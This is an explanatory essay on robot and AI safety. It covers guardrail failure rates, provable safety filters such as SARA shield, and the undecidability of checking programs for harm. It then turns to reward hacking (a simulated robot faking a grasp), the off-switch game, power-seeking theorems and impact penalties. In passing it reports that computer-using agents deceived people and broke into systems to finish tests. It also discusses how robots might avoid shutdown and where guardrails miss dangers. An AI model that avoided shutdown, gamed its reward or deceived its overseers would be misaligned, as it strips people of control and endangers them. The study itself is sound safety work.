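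For Astra's 276 clean runs in simulation, the limit p is about 1.1%. But the runs were not independent, because they were 92 tasks, each run three times. If repeating a task always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 92 tests, and the limit would rise to 3.2%. The tasks also belong to 19 families, and tasks within a family have the same layout and hazard but different objects. If all the tasks in a family always had the same result, the limit would be about 15%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

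The 1.1% rate comes from a test made up of hazardous situations. Most tasks are not hazardous, so the rate across all of a robot's work would be lower. If a robot did a thousand tasks a day and one in a hundred resembled those in the test, it would face ten such tasks a day. At 1.1%, it would do harm or come close to it about once every nine days. For comparison, a safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours.

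These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. To show that it is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent clean runs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a simulated run costs $0.79, so 30,000 would cost about $24,000, which a robot company could easily afford. Inventing that many different hazards would be harder. Physical tests would also be harder, because someone has to put the phone back on the table after each run.

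Even 30,000 runs without harm would be evidence only about the planner, guardrail and kinds of scene tested. When Zhu and colleagues put a different model behind Astra's gates, one of the 276 runs was harmful.

### Should the check be separate?

Developers could try to train the planner itself to be safe instead of adding a guardrail. *HazardArena* (2026), which presents a set of tests for learned controllers, reports that a physical robot arm whose controller was trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of those tasks and 39.6% of matching unsafe ones. After training that included refusals, the arm completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the unsafe ones. These results cover only five families of tasks, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of hazards.

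The main argument for a separate check is that a planner has a task to finish, whereas a guardrail only judges the planner's proposals. In Alt's tests, models often noticed a hazard and carried on because they had been instructed to. The robot's software can also enforce a guardrail's decisions, while a planner can ignore a constitution, as Gemini 4 Argon sometimes seemed to do with the 13 rules. Finally, a robot company can add a guardrail to a commercial model it cannot retrain.

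A second check is also useful against misuse. People have induced AI models that control robots to act harmfully. Sermanet and colleagues took seven dangerous driving commands from such cases and asked a second model to judge them against the camera images. It caught five without a constitution or any special prompting, and all seven with some of the constitutions. The test was tiny, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the second model or the cameras.

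How much a guardrail helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous in 10% of hazardous situations and the guardrail misses 10% of dangerous proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of hazardous situations end in harm. If both fail in the same situations, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the guardrail would prevent nothing. Shared mistakes are quite likely, because both models depend on the same cameras and may learn from similar data. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, two models mistook a baby doll for a bag, and a guardrail that made the same error would not have detected the danger.

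LEASH also has gaps. When the weak GPT-6 Luna was the planner, at least 25 unsafe actions got past the action gate. During a long skill, LEASH checks only gripper openings and pouring, so it could miss a hand that moves under a knife halfway through. Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, long enough for a person to walk about three metres.

Some harm also comes from poor control of movement rather than from misjudging what an action means. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna struck the tabletop because they controlled the arm badly, and Grok hit the robot's wrist camera. A guardrail that checks whether a cup belongs on a coaster is poorly suited to catching a clumsy movement. Catching one requires a safety filter, which checks the motion itself.

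## Can a robot be proved safe?

Engineers can prove that a robot's motion will stay within a limit, and some of these proofs hold however badly the AI model controlling the robot behaves. But each proof depends on assumptions about people and sensors, and covers only harms that someone has described mathematically.

A proof that a robot is safe covers every possible run. It needs a model of the world, a stated limit, and an argument that nothing in the model can make the robot break that limit. Testing can't give the same assurance, because a robot that passes 276 runs could still fail the next one.

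Suppose an arm with a reach of 1.8 metres stands 2.5 metres from a walkway. The model assumes that the base stays bolted to the floor and the arm keeps its length. The limit is that no part of the arm enters the walkway, and the argument is that 1.8 is less than 2.5. No command or training could make the arm break that limit. But the model leaves out anything the arm carries, so the proof doesn't rule out the arm letting go of a parcel in mid-swing and hitting somebody on the walkway.

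### A speed limit that depends on distance

That proof holds only while people stay away from the robot. Where people come closer, engineers can add a *safety filter*, a separate program that checks each proposed motion against mathematical limits and overrides unsafe ones.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. For a robot moving straight towards a person, h could be the distance d between them minus a minimum distance d_min. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to its current size:

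rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

If the person stands still, h falls at the robot's approach speed v, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ a(d − d_min)

With a = 2 per second and d_min = 0.3 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1.3 metres away and up to 0.4 metres per second at 0.5 metres. At 0.3 metres the limit is zero.

The robot can never get closer than 0.3 metres, because the rule makes it slow down as it nears that distance. A robot that starts 1.3 metres away has 1 metre to spare. If it always moves as fast as the rule allows, it has 14 cm to spare after one second and 2 cm after two, and the spare distance never reaches zero.

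The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If a learned controller commands a speed of 1 metre per second at a distance of 0.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.4, but it would leave a command of 0.2 unchanged. The method doesn't depend on how the controller computes its command, so it works even for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The proof assumes that the robot can slow down as quickly as the limit requires. At 1.3 metres, a robot moving at the limit has to slow down by 4 metres per second every second. If its brakes are too weak for that, it will come too close even though the mathematics is right.

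### What changes when the person walks

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, h falls at the sum of both speeds. The robot's share is then whatever the person leaves over:

v ≤ 2(d − 0.3) − 1.6

| Distance | Speed limit, person standing still | Speed limit, person walking forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 1.6 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s | Back away at 1.2 m/s |
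| 0.3 m | 0 | Back away at 1.6 m/s |

Below 1.1 metres, stopping is no longer enough. A mobile robot might be able to retreat at walking pace until it reached a wall, but an arm bolted to the floor soon runs out of room. No filter can guarantee that such an arm stays at least 0.3 metres from a person determined to touch it.

A fixed arm can't prevent all contact, but engineers can make sure that it has stopped, or is moving too gently to injure anyone, by the time contact happens.

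### The SARA shield

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a safety filter around that limit and called it SARA shield. It uses *reachability analysis*, which means computing every place that something could get to within a given time. On their test arm, the shield went through these steps about every 6 milliseconds:

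1. It takes the next small piece of the motion that the controller has requested and attaches a braking plan, which would bring the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
2. It computes everywhere each part of the robot could be until that stop.
3. It computes everywhere each part of the person's body could be over the same period, assuming that no part moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If stopping takes 0.2 seconds, a hand could be anywhere within 0.32 metres of its starting point, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.
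4. If the two regions don't overlap, the motion passes. If they do, the shield checks whether the robot could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. It then compares the robot's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
5. If the motion passes, the arm carries out its next piece. Otherwise the arm carries out the last braking plan that passed.

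The trapping check greatly affects the permitted speed. For a tool with a sharp edge, the energy limit at the hand is 0.02 joules if the robot could trap the hand and 0.375 joules if the hand could move away. For an arm with an effective mass of about 4.3 kg, as in one of the experiments, these limits correspond to about 0.10 and 0.42 metres per second.

### Why the guarantee doesn't run out

The proof that the shield works indefinitely uses induction. It shows that the first step is safe and that each safe step leads to another safe step.

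The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at the start of some cycle, the arm has a verified braking plan. If the new motion passes the shield's check, the arm carries out the first piece of it and has the new motion's braking plan to follow if needed. If the new motion fails, the arm follows the old braking plan, which is still good because the shield checked it against every movement the person could make before the arm stopped. Either way, the arm starts the next cycle with a verified way to stop, and the same reasoning applies again.

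This argument doesn't depend on the controller's intentions. It holds whether the controller is a careful planner, a badly trained network or a program that an intruder has taken over, provided that the intruder can't also change the shield or its sensors.

### What the proof assumes

Thumm and colleagues state their assumptions, some of which are more realistic than others. They assume that the arm follows its planned path to within a known error, which a good industrial controller can do. They also assume that the shield has a map of everything a person could be trapped against, which is reasonable in a factory but much less so in a home, where people move the chairs.

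The proof also assumes that the system can measure the person's position to within a known error, for which the experiments used a motion-tracking system. A proof that starts from a measured position would not have covered the kneeling worker whom the forklift's sensor missed in 2015.

A hand snatching something off a table can move faster than the assumed 1.6 metres per second. The proof also assumes that people don't actively move into harmful contact, so it doesn't cover someone who falls onto a stationary tool.

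The shield also limits only the initial blow. The arm needs a separate mechanism to release someone it keeps pressing on, as the robot in Michigan did in 1984. In the experiments, a force sensor triggered such a mechanism within a tenth of a second.

Finally, the induction requires a final state in which the robot can safely stay. A complete stop works for a fixed arm, but not for a humanoid that falls over without power. Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work.

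### What the shield costs

Proofs have a reputation for making robots uselessly slow. To test this, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within reach of a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along its path under different safety methods, compared with an arm that had no protection at all. These are the results for a blunt tool:

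| Method | Share of the unprotected arm's path | Provably safe under the same assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

A constant slow speed does not guarantee safety, because even a light robot moving at 0.25 metres per second can injure someone if its tool is sharp. On a real arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment.

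The researchers also drove the arm into a force-measuring device that imitated five body parts, using four tool shapes and five collisions for each combination. None of the 100 collisions exceeded its force limit. The researchers gave the shield the location of the "body part", so the test checked the energy calculation but not the ability to find a person.

### Replacing motion tracking with cameras

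Factories are unlikely to put tracking markers on their workers. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) connected SARA shield to cameras and neural networks that estimate where a person's joints are and predict where they will move next.

A neural network has no known maximum error, so the researchers estimated one statistically. They used a method called conformal prediction to compare the network's predictions with recordings in which the true positions were known. They then drew a sphere around each predicted joint, large enough to have contained the true position 99.99% of the time. The resulting regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the usual worst-case regions, so the robot has to stop less often.

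They calculated a rate of at most 9.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours, for a person who spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. This rate is just inside the range for performance level d. They call the result "necessary but not sufficient" for that level, which also requires safeguards against hardware and software faults. Their system has only one channel, with no backup.

The figure also depends heavily on the test data. All the recordings came from one person, and the researchers removed any in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present. The induction is as sound as before, but the result now depends on whether workers move like the person in the recordings.

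### Filters on learned controllers

Several groups have recently added safety filters to learned controllers. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) used a braking plan like SARA's with controllers trained on human demonstrations. The robot had to sort blocks beside a person, take a block from someone's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face.

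Without the filter, the robot broke a safety limit in every run and was breaking one 56% of the time. With the filter, it broke none, and its average success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it.

A control barrier function had a success rate of 43% on the sorting task, compared with 80% for braking. It pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions that the training demonstrations didn't include, and the controller often failed to recover. Braking keeps the arm on its intended path, so the controller only has to handle a delay. However, braking can't get the arm around a stationary obstacle such as a vase.

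Barrier filters are better suited to obstacles like that. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) applied one to the output of π0.5, a general model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The filter protects the whole arm and treats anything in the gripper as part of it. In simulation, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks.

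The guarantee holds only if the cameras never make an obstacle look smaller than it is. The filtered arm still collided in 8.8% of the simulated runs. If the theorem is correct, either one of its assumptions failed in each of those runs or the software didn't match the mathematics.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a barrier filter with the same model and moving obstacles. The collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3% in simulation, and from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16 on a small physical arm.

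These reductions are useful, but nobody would accept a guard that failed in three of 16 runs. Agarwal's proof assumes a stationary obstacle and exact measurements. The working system updates the obstacle's position only every fifth control step, and its rule has no term for the obstacle's speed. In the earlier example, leaving out that term would let the robot advance at 0.4 metres per second when it should be backing away at 1.2. If the filter can't find a command that satisfies the rule, it carries out the controller's original command. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

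### Why no program can check every program

All these filters check motions. A more ambitious checker would examine the robot's whole program before anyone switches it on and allow only programs that will never harm people, but computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no checker could do this for every program.

Alan Turing proved the original result, on the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

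Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a program like this:

```
run program T on input I
harm a human
```

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" describes a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people once T finishes. Running T by itself affects nobody, so the program does harm only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and that is impossible. The paper concludes that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

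The theorem rules out any single method of checking that works for all programs, including those designed to defeat it. It doesn't show that any particular robot is impossible to check. A program that only ever outputs "stay still", for example, is obviously harmless. A robot's builders need to check only the program they intend to use, and they can write it in a way that makes checking easy.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply. They suggest starting with a few components proved to behave acceptably and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method can produce an unlimited number of provable programs, although it doesn't cover most programs.

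One of their designs adds a judge to an ordinary AI model. The model produces an output, and if the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a default that the judge is known to accept. The model has to finish within a fixed number of steps, or there might be no output to judge. A simple neural network always does, but an AI agent that runs in a loop may not, so the designers have to limit its steps.

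SARA shield has much the same structure. Its judge is the check on contact energy, and its default is the last verified braking plan. It never has to determine whether the controller is harmless, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be too general for such restrictions. That may well be true of its reasoning, but verifying what an arm's motors do is a much smaller problem, because the arm can make only a limited range of movements in the next 0.2 seconds.

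The amount of computation required is often the more serious obstacle. Melo and colleagues point out that one could in principle check a neural network by trying every possible input. But an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has 2^32,768 possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending proofs to AI systems in general, an approach they called *guaranteed safe AI*. It would require a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. The proof could set a limit on a probability, for example by showing that a forbidden outcome has less than one chance in a million.

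SARA shield already does this on a small scale. Its world model contains positions and speeds, its specification is a table of energy limits, and its verifier is the reachability check.

The main objection to proving safety on a larger scale is that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of harm to people. Suppose a household robot gently hands a bowl of peanuts to someone with an allergy. The arm never nears an energy limit, so SARA shield would allow every movement. Forbidding the action would require a world model that includes the contents of the bowl and the person's medical history, and a specification that defines how much risk is acceptable. Attempts to write a general rule against harm failed for the same reason.

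Kim and colleagues point out that filters for motion depend on somebody defining the unsafe states beforehand. Those states are harder to define when the harm is social. Ramnauth and colleagues built a system that supervises AI models in settings such as autism therapy at home and schools. They say it offers no absolute formal guarantee, partly because social norms are hard to turn into rules that a program can check.

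An AI model can narrow the gap by translating meaning into geometry. In Agarwal's system, a model looks at the scene and names the object that the arm should avoid, and the filter then keeps the arm away from it. But the proof doesn't cover the naming step, so if the model names the wrong object, the filter will protect the wrong object.

A partial specification can still be useful, such as one that lets us prove a robot arm will not crush anyone but leaves out allergies. The danger is that people hear "proved safe" and assume the proof covers every hazard.

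### Proofs are getting cheaper

Until recently, most proofs about real software would have been too expensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which reduces the expert work needed. Trying to prove a program correct also often exposes bugs, which somebody has to fix before the proof can succeed.

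People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI model that wrote it, because a separate program checks every step and rejects faulty proofs. Writing proofs is therefore a good use for an AI model that sometimes makes mistakes.

The induction behind SARA shield covers only the mathematics, so a programming error could still make the shield approve a motion that it should reject. A machine-checked proof that the code matches the mathematics would rule out that kind of error, and robot makers might soon be able to afford one.

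Safety around people is harder to define exactly than many security properties of software. A proof can show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but "does not harm anyone" has no such exact definition. Even for a robot arm, a proof checker can confirm that the shield accounts for a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, but somebody still has to find out how fast people's hands move.

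## Could a robot harm people in order to finish its task?

A robot could harm someone because the harm helps it finish its task, or because nothing in its objective counts against the harm. It could do so without anger, fear or a wish to hurt anybody. Better predictions don't remove the danger and may increase it, because a robot that better predicts the effects of its actions can find more ways to raise its score.

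The recorded robot deaths don't appear to involve a robot harming someone to finish its task. Among the injuries, the closest case is perhaps the fallen humanoid that kicked a man in the nose, if Chen is right that its training rewarded it for getting up by any means. Most of the evidence comes from AI agents that work on computers. In 2026, some of them deceived real people and broke into real systems to finish a test.

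### A reward that misses what was meant

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train simulated robots without writing a reward by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the intended behaviour. Software inferred a reward from those choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to score well on it. A simulated body learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip.

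The method went wrong with a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. The person judging the clips mistook this for a successful grasp, and the training reinforced the behavior.

Nobody had programmed the robot to deceive, and it probably had no concept of a camera or a judge. The researchers wanted it to grasp the object, but their training rewarded anything that looked like a grasp from one angle, including hovering in front of the object. They fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

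That fix was easy once somebody had noticed the problem. But a robot that exploits a flaw in its reward will often look successful by the measure its makers are using. The consequences are also worse when the task involves people. Suppose a care robot earns a point for every hour in which a patient doesn't call for help. It could earn points by looking after the patient, but it could also earn them by moving the call button out of reach.

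### Harm as a side effect

A robot can also cause damage while doing exactly what its makers intended. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every square metre of clean floor and loses 0.01 points for every second it takes. If knocking over a vase saves five seconds, the robot gains 0.05 points, because its reward includes no penalty for knocking over the vase.

A programmer could subtract 100 points from the robot's score for a broken vase. The robot would then go around vases but might still drive over a laptop cable or a sleeping cat. The programmer has to list everything in the house that matters, whereas a human cleaner already knows most of it.

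A robot like this has no reason to avoid the damage, because its reward counts only the five seconds saved. An impatient human cleaner might also knock over a vase, but would usually feel that something had been lost.

### Why a coffee robot might avoid its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a 2008 argument by Stephen Omohundro to answer people who say an AI system has no reason to resist shutdown unless a programmer gives it an instinct for survival. Omohundro argued that even a robot that is completely indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would stop it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

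Staying switched on is then an *instrumental goal*, a goal that a system pursues because it helps with the system's task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea in his *instrumental convergence thesis*, arguing that some instrumental goals are useful for so many different purposes that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

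For a robot that fetches coffee, the argument runs as follows:

1. The robot compares possible plans and chooses the one with the best chance of achieving its objective.
2. Its objective is to deliver the coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off on the way.
3. It predicts that someone might switch it off.
4. It has a plan that would make this less likely, such as keeping away from that person or blocking the switch.
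5. Nothing in its objective counts heavily enough against that plan.

If all five premises are true, the robot will avoid the switch. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone stops the robot on the direct route, and a detour avoids this but has a 1% chance of causing a spill. The direct route then succeeds 95% of the time and the detour 99%, so the robot would take the detour, even if the person wanted to stop it because a child had crawled into its path.

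The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether real robots satisfy them.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and an *optimal* policy earns as much reward as possible. The paper examines what optimal policies would usually do if we knew the robot's surroundings but not its reward.

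Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The right path leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any of them for good. These four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so a robot that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown in the other 18, which is three-quarters of the orders. With 999 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the possible orders.

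The theorem extends this counting argument to much larger and less predictable environments. If the environment has the right symmetries, then for any set of rewards, a policy that avoids shutdown is optimal for most ways of arranging those rewards among the states.

Turner and colleagues also define power as roughly the best score a robot could achieve from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in one state averages 1/2, while a robot that can choose between two states averages 2/3, and one that can choose among three averages 3/4. More options give a robot more power, and shutdown leaves it with only one option.

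None of this depends on giving the robot human feelings, so the theorem is a good answer to people who think that fears of power-seeking machines come only from treating AI systems as if they were human. But it doesn't show that any actual robot will resist shutdown, because of what it assumes:

- The policy is optimal. Trained robots rarely act optimally in complicated surroundings.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and the robot always knows which one it is in.
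- Every rearrangement of the reward counts equally. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and they usually try to choose good ones.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge all three limits, though they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power would take power away from others. Keeping one's options open can be harmless or helpful. Their theory suggests, for example, that optimal robots tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. The cleaning robot breaks it anyway because its particular reward favours speed, so a result about "most rewards" can tell us little about one robot.

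Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that needn't be optimal. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramár argued that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* says it is an open question whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable at all. It also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, and that a network can earn reward in training without coming to aim at it.

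### What philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would do. Gallow finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and leave more choices open later. Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

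A bias towards leaving less to chance can be slight, and it can favour harmless actions as well as harmful ones. A coffee robot with this bias might disable its off switch, but it might also wait in the kitchen until the corridor was empty.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. Suppose someone changes a robot's goal from fetching coffee to fetching tea. Before the change, the robot does what fetching coffee requires. Afterwards, it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to do what its goal at the time requires.

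This may be right about what rationality requires, but a planner doesn't have to be rational in the philosopher's sense to be dangerous. If its software scores each plan by the expected number of coffees delivered, a plan in which someone switches the robot to tea will get a low score, and the planner will avoid it. The timing argument also applies only to changes of goal, so it doesn't address the off switch.

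Bostrom's argument assumes that certain actions "promote" a wide range of goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that neither of two accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports Bostrom's conclusion. For a robot with a numerical objective, however, the programmer has already settled what promotion means, because an action promotes the objective if it raises the expected score.

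These objections seriously weaken the claim that almost any intelligent machine would seek power. They weaken the argument about the coffee robot much less, because it depends on one machine's objective and options.

That argument applies only to systems that plan ahead, model what people might do, and have many actions to choose from. A welding arm running a fixed program meets none of these conditions, and most narrow machines don't meet at least one of them. A household robot that uses a foundation model to plan could meet all three.

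The one exception is a learned controller, which could acquire the same habit without planning if people sometimes stopped it during training and some of its movements happened to get in their way. Those movements would earn more reward, so training would strengthen them, just as it strengthened the fake grasp.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their *off-switch game*, a robot can take an action at once and bypass the person, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is, and the person knows more about it.

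Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and that switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it defers to a person who never makes a mistake, that person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6. Deferring is better because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

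Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. They allow a good action with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Deferring is therefore worth 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4, still twice as much as acting.

The answer changes if the robot is more confident. At a probability of 0.9, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and deferring is worth 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.7, so the robot overrides the person.

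| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer | Switch off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | Switch off |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Act or defer |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | Act at once |

If p is the robot's probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring to the person is worth p − e. Deferring is worth more when p < 1 − e, so the robot defers only when its probability that the action is good is lower than the probability that the person judges correctly.

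A robot is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. If it estimates a 0.9 probability that its action is good when the true probability is 0.6, it acts and gets 0.2 on average, instead of the 0.4 it would have got by deferring.

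A constant error rate may be too pessimistic about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, with a probability of allowing an action worth U equal to

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 20% of the time when the stakes are +1 or −1 would err only about once in 1,000 times when they are +5 or −5. The robot would then need to be more than 99.9% confident to override that person on a serious matter. This is reassuring only if the model describes people well, and people in an emergency often have half a second to react and a poor view of what is happening.

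Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would keep proposing useless actions. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available, so it would be largest for general-purpose robots.

The result also assumes that the robot's objective is the person's good. A robot that maximises parcels learns nothing useful when someone presses the switch, because downtime reduces the number of parcels it handles whatever the person's reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot treats the press as a random event, deferring is never better than the best of its other choices. Their game also contains only one decision and one source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch and find out more before deciding whether to stop.

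*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance first picks how much the action is worth, as in the example above, and the robot then moves without knowing the result. Researchers can then work out the best choice for other beliefs and other kinds of human error, but the robot still needs a sensible estimate of its own reliability.

Industrial robots largely avoid this problem because their emergency stops work independently of the software. Pressing the button cuts the motor's power through a circuit that the software can't override. The robot could still keep people from reaching the button, so it makes sense to put the button where the robot can't reach it.

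### Penalising side effects

Another remedy is an *impact penalty*, a cost added to a system's objective for changing the world more than its task requires. The robot maximises

reward − λ × impact

where impact measures how different the world is from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Programmers then don't have to list every vase and cable.

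Suppose a robot carrying a drink across a room can either go straight and knock over a vase or go around it. The table gives invented figures for the reward and impact of each route, then the route's score for three values of λ.

| Plan | Reward | Impact | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, breaking the vase | 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 0 | −40 |
| Around the vase | 9 | 2 | 8.8 | 7 | −1 |
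| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.1, the robot breaks the vase, and with λ at 1, it goes around, as it should. With λ at 5, the best plan is to do nothing, because the penalty for moving even a cup exceeds the reward for the delivery. In this example, any value between 0.125 and 4.5 works, but the range will differ for every task, and a robot that does many kinds of task needs a λ that suits them all.

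A penalty for changing what would have happened if the robot had done nothing also discourages rescues, because catching a falling patient is a large change.

The programmer must also decide how to measure impact. Counting the objects that end up in a different place would score tidying a bedroom as a bigger impact than crushing a finger. Turner has worked on a measure of how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a range of other goals. This would penalize disabling an off switch, because doing so would increase that ability. But it could miss an injury that doesn't affect what the robot can do.

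### Choosing at random from the best tenth

The coffee robot's behavior and the fake grasp both result from searching hard for the highest score. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which searches less hard. It starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those recorded from people doing the job, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the best tenth.

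This limits how much more likely any harm can become. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 is harmful. In the worst case, every harmful action scores in the best tenth. That tenth contains 1,000 of every 10,000 actions, so the chance of picking a harmful one is 1 in 1,000, ten times the ordinary rate. A robot that always took the highest-scoring action could choose a harmful one every time.

The guarantee applies to each choice separately, so the total risk grows with repetition. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 per choice, a robot that makes a thousand choices can expect one harmful action and has a 63% chance of at least one. A thousand ordinary actions carry about a 10% chance of at least one. A parcel-sorting arm could make a thousand picks within a working day, so this remedy suits rare decisions much better than repetitive work. To keep the expected number of harmful actions below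 0.01 over a million choices, the harmful share of ordinary actions would have to be below one in a billion, and no recording of human work is long enough to establish that.

Applying the method to each small step weakens it further. Suppose a harm requires three particular steps in a row, and the robot normally has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each one. The harm then happens once in a million attempts. If the robot picks from the best tenth at every step, each chance can rise to 1 in 10, and the harm can happen once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but then somebody has to record many of them.

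Choosing from a larger share would be safer, but the robot would perform less well. Choosing from the best half, for example, at most doubles the risk. If the people in the recordings were careless, the robot's baseline risk would be higher.

### What software agents did in 2026

The arguments so far concern what a robot might do, but AI agents that work on computers have recently provided evidence about what capable systems do when they can't finish a task in the intended way.

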